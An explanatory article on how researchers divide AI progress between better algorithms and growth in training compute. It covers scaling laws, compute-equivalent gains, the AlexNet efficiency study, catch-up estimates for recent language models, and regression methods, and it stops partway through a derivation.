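# How Much of AI Progress Comes from Better Algorithms and How Much from More Compute

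## What it means to divide AI progress between algorithms and compute

Developers improve AI systems mainly by using more computation for training and by finding methods that get better results from the same computation. Since about 2012 both have happened at once, often in the same model, so comparing this year's best system with last year's shows only their combined effect. To separate the two, researchers usually ask how much computation an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

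The idea of dividing progress between algorithms and compute is older than large language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Johannes Fichte and two co-authors ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms had improved performance about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

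The split between algorithms and compute affects who can build strong AI systems and how soon. If progress comes mostly from better methods, developers with modest budgets can catch up, and a fixed stock of chips will support increasingly strong models. If it comes mostly from compute, progress depends on chips, electricity and money. Most studies call every improvement that growth in training compute does not explain "algorithmic progress", so the term usually includes better data as well as better model design (the architecture, the optimizer and the training recipe).

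### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training compute is approximately

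$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more operations.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ in its database. An Nvidia H800, a data-centre chip, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a single one running at full speed would need about ten years to do this much computation.

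The figure normally covers only the run that produced the released model. It leaves out experiments and abandoned models, which use a lot of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model in training predicts the next token by giving every candidate a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. Some report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between.

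No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and even a perfect predictor could only assign each word the right probability. That predictor's remaining loss is called the irreducible loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as the model, the data or the compute grows. Ho and colleagues start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

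$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error from having a finite amount of text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term but leave the third unchanged, so developers increase model size and data together.

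For any compute budget, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. If a developer always uses that split, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

$$L = E + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The reducible loss is what remains after subtracting the irreducible loss. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, it forms a straight line whose steepness is the scaling exponent $\gamma$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.15, and tripling compute lowers the reducible loss by about 15%. A small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute, which is one reason to state gains in terms of compute rather than loss.

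Finding the right split of compute between parameters and training tokens is algorithmic progress. The 2022 scaling law required no new architecture, but it prescribed a different balance from the one developers had been following. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

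Suppose an old method needs $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to reach some loss and a new method needs $10^{22}$. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3 because the old one needs three times as much compute to match it. Now suppose the developer switches to the new method and also raises the training budget fourfold, from $10^{22}$ to $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the CEG, so it grows twelvefold, from $10^{22}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old method on twelve times the original budget.

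Gains from better algorithms and more compute multiply, as they do in the work on optimization software that Ho and colleagues review. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made one class of solver 50 times faster and better hardware made it 20 times faster, for a combined speed-up of 1,000 times.

Effective compute is defined only relative to a reference algorithm, the older method to which a new one is compared. It also depends on the measure of performance, since a new method may cut the compute needed for mathematics problems by a factor of ten but save very little on general text. Researchers usually measure older language models by their loss. For recent models, they often use test scores or an aggregate such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

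Quoting a single CEG also carries an assumption about the shape of the lines. If a new method multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same factor $g$, its law is

$$L = E + \frac{K}{(gC)^{\gamma}}$$

On the logarithmic plot, this moves the old line left by $\log g$ without changing its slope, so the horizontal gap between the lines is the same everywhere and one number describes it. Anson Ho draws the picture this way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, but calls it oversimplified because the new line can be steeper than the old one. The gain then grows with scale, and a CEG holds only for the amount of compute at which someone measured it.

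### Three architectures

Much of the later evidence compares three designs for language models.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, processes text one token at a time. It summarizes the preceding text in a fixed-length list of numbers called the state. At each token, trained components called gates produce values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much of the result to pass on. The gates preserve information over many more steps than earlier networks of this kind could, but that information still has to fit in the fixed-length state. The network also cannot start on the 500th token until it finishes the 499th, which leaves chips that can do thousands of operations at once partly idle. A FLOP count does not include this idle time, so a CEG in FLOP can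 understate how much slower an LSTM is to train in practice.

In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which has no running state. A Transformer language model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. This operation, called attention, links a token directly to any earlier one, however far back. An ordinary layer, called the feed-forward layer, then processes the result for each token separately, and the model repeats these two steps many times. Because the training text is known in advance, the model can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. But attention compares tokens pair by pair, so the computation it needs grows with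 the square of the passage's length. The $6ND$ formula ignores this computation, which is usually harmless. GPT-3 and nearly all the leading language models since are Transformers.

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a Transformer with a different feed-forward layer. The layer holds many small networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. In the formula for training compute, $N$ has to be the number of active parameters. With roughly 15 trillion training tokens, that gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, close to the $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ in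 Epoch's database. Using the full parameter count would make the estimate 18 times too high. The design reduces only the arithmetic, since the hardware still has to hold all the experts in memory.

### How fast training compute has grown

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counted as notable if, for example, its paper was highly cited, it set a record on a recognized benchmark or many people used it. The growth rate depends on which models are included. Training compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. For the ten largest language models, it grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

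Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. This estimate covers a different group of models and a different period from the 4.1-fold estimate, so the gap between them doesn't establish that growth has accelerated. It also agrees with what Sevilla and Roldán had already found for the largest language models. The growth comes from using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

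Some of Epoch's estimates for individual models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image classifier) | September 2012 | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Transformer (the original, for translation) | June 2017 | $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
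| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ |

From GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold in a little over five years, or slightly more than fourfold a year.

### Why compute has become harder to observe

The numbers for the newest models in that table are much less certain than the number for GPT-3, because OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter and token counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024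 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Outsiders therefore estimate a model's compute. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch works from the hardware and how long it ran, or counts operations from the architecture and the amount of data. When it can do neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. That last method is reasonable for tracking how large models have become, but it is circular for separating compute from algorithms. If a model scores well because of a better algorithm, the method will mistake the algorithmic gain for extra compute.

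GPT-5 shows how much the division between algorithms and compute can depend on estimates of training compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, though the exact numbers are uncertain. By its account, OpenAI used a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stage after the main pass over text. If so, all of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 counts as efficiency. This comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. The comparison also leaves open how to count the compute of a large model that writes training text for a smaller one. Leaving it out makes the smaller model look more efficient than it is.

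The same analysis shows that the growth rate of training compute depends on which models are counted. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6-fold a year. The fivefold annual trend describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models.

Studies of algorithmic progress use these quantities for different purposes. Some measure how fast efficiency rises, meaning the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Others try to identify what causes the rise, which could be one new architecture, many small refinements or cleaner data. Others estimate the rise's share of overall progress, which depends on how fast compute grew in the same period. For example, if efficiency triples each year, it contributes less than compute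 when compute grows fivefold a year, but more when compute grows 1.6-fold.

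## Tracking how much compute a fixed level of performance needs

The simplest way to measure how fast efficiency rises is to hold performance fixed and see how much less compute is needed to reach it each year. A researcher picks a level of performance, such as 60% on a particular test, and collects models with a known score, release date and training compute. The researcher keeps the first model that reached 60% and each later one that did so with less compute than all the earlier models that reached it. On a graph of training compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic axis, these models lie roughly along a falling line, and its slope gives the rate.

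If the line falls by $s$ powers of ten a year, then

$$\text{yearly reduction in compute} = 10^{s}, \qquad \text{halving time} = \frac{12 \times \log_{10} 2}{s} \text{ months}$$

Suppose the first model to reach 60% used $10^{24}$ FLOP in January 2023, and the model that reached it with the least compute in January 2025 used $10^{23}$. The line falls by one power of ten in two years, so $s$ is 0.5. The compute needed falls about 3.2-fold a year and halves about every seven months.

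This calculation needs no scaling law and no assumption about how performance rises with compute. But it covers only one level on one test.

### AlexNet-level image classification

The best-known early example is from image classification. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.

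They counted compute as the product of three numbers: the operations per image, the number of training images (about 1.28 million) and the number of passes through those images before the network matched AlexNet. These designs each set a new record:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
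| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The number of images is the same in every row, so it cancels out. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image and EfficientNet took 4 at 0.39 billion, so AlexNet used 44 times as much compute, which is the headline figure. GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but far fewer passes, while the ShuffleNets saved compute mostly by using fewer operations per image. Two newer designs, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy, so neither is on the line.

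A 44-fold fall in seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown compared this with Moore's law, which would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same period. Together the two gains would make an AlexNet-level network roughly 480 times cheaper to train. The factor of 11 is calculated from a doubling every two years, not measured on real chips. Hernandez and Brown note in *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the work, that the actual trend in the cost of computation had recently slowed.

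The researchers retrained most of the networks rather than relying on compute figures from old papers. They used open-source versions, mainly the example models that come with the PyTorch software library, and largely kept the suggested settings. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for that network.

The measured efficiency gain depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The suggested schedule cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes, so many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although final accuracy hardly changed. The gain also depends on the starting point. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and the other 28 added the last 0.3 points. If its training had stopped at 62 passes, the gain would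 have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Hernandez and Brown thought that the factor of 44 was more likely to be too low than too high. Developers tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and shrinking one of them, ResNet-50, to a size better suited to that level cut the compute by a factor of 2.1. The figure also leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed enormous amounts to reach the same accuracy. However, it also excludes the compute for the automated search through many candidate designs that produced EfficientNet, which makes the gain look larger.

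They found faster rates on other tasks, though from fewer data points. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 LSTM-based system in 2017 with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero roughly a year later with about eight times less compute. Both Go systems came from the same research group, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pace of a whole field.

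### Easy and hard thresholds

A rate measured at AlexNet's accuracy might not hold at a higher one. Hernandez and Brown checked this at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, and found almost the same rate: the compute needed fell tenfold in four years, a halving time of 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried a wider range of accuracy levels and found that the choice of level can greatly affect the measured rate. They scored only the network's first guess, a stricter measure on which AlexNet gets about 63%.

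| First-guess accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The halving time varies about tenfold between the easiest level and the hardest. This means that the compute needed falls 3-fold a year at the easiest level and 250,000-fold a year at the hardest. Nearly all of this difference comes from the last row, which is close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved at the time. The rate changes slowly across the easier levels, which may be why Hernandez and Brown saw so little difference between the two levels they studied.

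The reason is that an old method may have a limit that a new one does not share. Suppose each method's error follows $E + K/C^{\gamma}$, with the same $K$ and $\gamma$ but different floors $E$. To reach an error of $\tau$, the old method needs more compute than the new one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\tau - E_{\text{new}}}{\tau - E_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

If the old method has an error floor of 10%, the new one has a floor of 8%, and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the old method needs only 1.4 times as much compute as the new one to reach an error of 30%. It needs 10 times as much to reach 12% and more than 200 times as much to reach 10.5%, and it cannot reach 10% with any amount of compute. Algorithms therefore look unimportant at an easy level, where scaling up the old design would have been enough, and seem to explain nearly everything at a hard one. Both results can be correct for their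 own level, but neither is the rate of algorithmic progress in general.

A line tracking the compute needed for a fixed level of performance never shows an infinite gain, because it begins only once a model has reached that level. But models have usually reached hard levels only recently, so the lines for those levels are short and contain few models.

### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Retraining every large language model would be far too expensive, so studies of them combine published test scores with outside estimates of compute. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

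Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries that he thought were wrong, and kept only the models whose estimates Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. He measured performance with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index is an average of ten benchmarks. He then set a threshold at every fifth point on the index. For each threshold, he fitted a line to the models that had reached or exceeded it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so.

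| Index score | Models on the line | First and last release | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
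| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year, or a halving time of about three months. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, with less weight on the lowest scores and none on scores of 50 and above. That average is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, and it gives a halving time of two months.

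Drawing on earlier studies as well as his own data, he expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He had previously put the rate at about 3-fold a year, which was Ho and colleagues' estimate for the years up to 2023. That estimate covered only the main training pass over text, whereas his data also reflects gains from post-training.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$, an 11-fold saving. At 60-fold a year, that saving should have taken 7.1 months. The match is less impressive because the newer model offsets some of the saving by writing out long reasoning before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against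 8.5 million for the older model.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute needed for a model to score 65 would be about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. Testing this prediction requires scores on a comparable index, but Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the index's contents over time.

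### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly other models can match a capability with less compute once one model has reached it. He distinguishes this from algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is the amount by which better algorithms raise the best performance available for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress determines how soon a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. Frontier progress matters more for predicting how quickly the strongest systems would improve if, for example, chip supplies stopped growing.

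Matching an existing capability can be easier than reaching it first. A strong model can generate training text for a smaller one (a form of distillation), and competitors can learn from the strong model that a capability is achievable and sometimes how to achieve it. But progress at the frontier could also be faster than progress in catching up. If extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, an old algorithm might need vastly more compute to match a new one's result.

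It is also harder to measure, because it depends on training runs nobody has done. Finding out how much compute 2012 methods would have needed to produce a 2025 model would require scaling them up that far. Researchers usually train old designs at several small sizes instead and extrapolate. Despite its careful retraining, the AlexNet study also measures catch-up, which is why Hernandez and Brown thought it missed the larger part of progress. Neither their 44-fold fall nor Scher's 16- to 60-fold rate can directly replace the algorithmic term in a forecast of the best models.

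### Where the extreme slopes come from

The 30,000-fold annual rate in Scher's table comes from six models released within seven months. The fitted line falls about 300-fold over that time, and extrapolating to a full year gives the 30,000-fold figure. Extrapolating from such a short period also magnifies errors in the data. If one compute estimate at the end of a line is wrong by a factor of three, the annual rate is off by a factor of about 1.2 for a seven-year line and by $3^6$, or more than 700, for a two-month line.

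*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made its own direct version of the calculation and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. It also contains an even more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. As a monthly rate of progress, that compounds to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, a year. OpenAI and xAI had different methods all along, but the calculation treats that difference as an improvement made in the month between the two releases.

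Errors in the compute estimates do not cancel out, either. Each line follows the models that used the least compute, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually keeps the model off the line unless it is the first model on it. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, because of a couple of models whose compute estimates he later judged mistaken.

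GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the earliest model in the data, so the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all begin with it. Weaker models had probably reached the lower scores earlier with less compute, but Scher had no usable figures for them. Starting from GPT-4 makes the later fall in compute at those scores look steeper than it was.

Commenters on the analysis raised several of these problems. One argued that the results depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that this was a large drop for one or two models to cause. The line at a score of 45 remains extreme even without Grok 3, at more than 3,000-fold a year.

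The same commenter thought such scattered results showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower results were generally above his old estimate of 3-fold. His reply is better support for a catch-up rate above 3-fold a year than for the 60 in his title. Leaving out only the line at 45 lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold. The median changes less when single models are removed, but it also depends on the data. It is 13-fold with only the confident compute estimates and 70-fold with every estimate in the database. The commenter's own forecast for the same DeepSeek threshold was $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a 13-fold fall in a year and well inside Scher's interval.

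### Benchmark tuning and missing models

Even with perfect compute estimates, the scores may favour newer models. Developers can train for the kinds of question that popular benchmarks contain, and test questions sometimes leak into training text. The index that Scher used also gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model operates software tools, and almost nobody was training models for those in 2023. This makes older models appear to need more compute than they would for the tasks their developers had in mind. Scher accepted benchmark-specific training and leakage as important limitations, but argued that it makes sense to judge models by the tasks people now care about. That approach does not measure how much less compute the old capabilities now need.

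The size of the tuning effect is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks those developers don't report. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by about two months' worth of progress, a difference that could have been due to chance. The test covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it is weak evidence of how a 2023 model would have done with equal preparation. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho concludes that tuning is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because some of the models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

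Artificial Analysis had also marked some of the older scores as estimates rather than test results. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested, the median stayed near 16-fold and the weighted average rose to about 70-fold.

Many closed models are missing because outsiders lack good estimates of their compute. Scher's example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which would have reached Grok 3's range earlier and plausibly with less compute. Including it might have made that line less steep. The commenter expected such gaps to lower estimates more often than raise them. Leaving out an efficient model makes progress look too fast if the model belongs at the beginning of the line, and too slow if it belongs at the end.

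Another objection was that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute on every answer. Scher counts reasoning as real algorithmic progress, and he argued that answering usually costs too little to affect whether someone can misuse a model. The commenter disagreed about ordinary economic tasks, where the cost of each answer often determines whether a model is worth using.

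### GPT-3's compute budget five years later

A comparison over a longer period avoids the problem of very short lines and gives a lower rate. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Epoch AI converts the difference in scores into a difference in compute, using the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This gives a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

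The two models used their training compute very differently. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. The newer model is a mixture-of-experts design, and OpenAI reports that it has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. By the $6ND$ formula, the compute used to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could train a model with 3.6 billion active parameters on about 14 trillion tokens.

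Over the five years between the two releases, a gain of 2-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 40 and a gain of 5-fold a year to about 4,000, so the total is uncertain by a factor of 100. The comparison also rests on one pair of models and one test, which was released after GPT-3, and gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers. The result is lower than Scher's median of 16, but it covers earlier years as well as his period, and it uses a test mostly of knowledge, whereas his index rewards recent skills such as using tools.

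## Statistical models fitted to published systems

Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance uses only a handful of models, and each level gives a different rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers can use many more models by fitting one equation to every published model with a known score, size and date, whether or not it set a record. In this method, called regression, the researcher chooses the form of the equation and a computer finds the coefficients that best fit the data. The result is a single rate of algorithmic progress for the whole period, but its accuracy depends on how suitable the chosen form is.

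### Separating compute from calendar time

The simplest version assumes that reducible loss falls as a power of training compute and also falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$\ln L = a - \gamma \ln C - \delta\,(Y - Y_0)$$

Here $L$ is the reducible loss, $C$ is training compute, $Y$ is the release date in years and $Y_0$ is a starting date. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the scaling exponent, and $\delta$ is the yearly fall in $\ln L$ at fixed compute. A year of better algorithms lowers $\ln L$ by $\delta$, while multiplying compute by $m$ lowers it by $\gamma \ln m$. The two are equal when $m = e^{\delta/\gamma}$, so

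$$\text{yearly reduction in compute} = e^{\delta/\gamma}, \qquad \text{halving time} = \frac{12\,\gamma \ln 2}{\delta} \text{ months}$$

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is therefore the effect of time divided by the effect of compute, $\gamma$. If the estimate of $\gamma$ is too low, the rate will be too high.

To estimate $\gamma$, the researcher needs models from the same year that used different amounts of compute. Comparing two models from 2019, one with a hundred times the compute of the other, shows the effect of compute because the date is the same for both. If every developer in a given year used the same compute, and $\ln C$ grew by $g$ a year, $\ln L$ would fall by $\gamma g + \delta$ each year, and the researcher could estimate only that sum, not $\gamma$ itself.

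For example, let reducible loss fall by 26% a year, which lowers $\ln L$ by 0.30, and let compute grow fourfold a year. These three accounts would all fit the data perfectly:

| Scaling exponent $\gamma$ | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to algorithms | Implied yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 100× |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 5× |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.8× |

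In real datasets, compute varies within a single year because small research groups and large companies publish models of very different sizes. But compute has grown as methods have improved, so much of the variation in compute is still correlated with publication date. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the choice of accuracy level strongly affects a measured rate, and they proposed the regression to avoid this problem. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, taking at most three models from any one paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks, whose reported results they found unreliable, and networks from automated design searches, which probably scale differently. Few of the papers included training compute, so the researchers estimated it from each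 network's architecture or from the hardware and training time.

Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(c) \times \sigma(d)$$

$$c = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(Y - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln C$$

$$d = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln D$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the number of training images. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy. When both terms are close to 1, the equation is close to an ordinary scaling law for the error rate.

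Better algorithms can help in two ways here. A compute-augmenting advance has the same effect as extra compute, and a data-augmenting advance has the same effect as extra training images. The fit gives $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.159$ and $\alpha_{\text{compute}} = 0.154$, so the doubling time of effective compute is

$$12 \times \ln 2 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 8 \text{ months}$$

Erdil and Besiroglu measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the dataset. The doubling times averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This means the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.4-fold to 10-fold.

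The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate is shorter: AlexNet's accuracy is easy to reach, and software libraries that run the same operations faster on the same chips may count as progress in their data but not in a retraining study. The second reason can apply only to networks whose compute they estimated from training time, because faster software does not change a count of operations.

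Most of the measured algorithmic progress was compute-augmenting, meaning it got more out of the same compute. Algorithms expanded effective compute by an estimated 101% a year (interval 25% to 215%) and effective data by an estimated 38% (interval −47% to 134%), so the data estimate is compatible with no progress. In the improvements between pairs of well-known networks, compute-augmenting advances contributed four to eleven times as much as data-augmenting ones. Epoch AI puts the compute-augmenting share of algorithmic progress at more than three-quarters.

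The dataset was barely large enough to estimate so many coefficients. Several different sets of values fitted almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets the fitting procedure produced a different set from the usual one. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild penalty on large coefficients to avoid unrealistic values for the effect of data. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year. Their nine-month estimate is an average over the decade and does not show that progress was steady.

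### Language models

Two years later Ho and colleagues, a group that included both Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the approach to text. They began with the scaling law in parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and gave each of its two error terms a factor that shrinks with time:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

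In this equation a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Its effective number of parameters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{(\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{param}})(Y-Y_0)}$$

and the formula for effective data has the same form. The doubling times, in years, follow by setting each growth factor to 2:

$$T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

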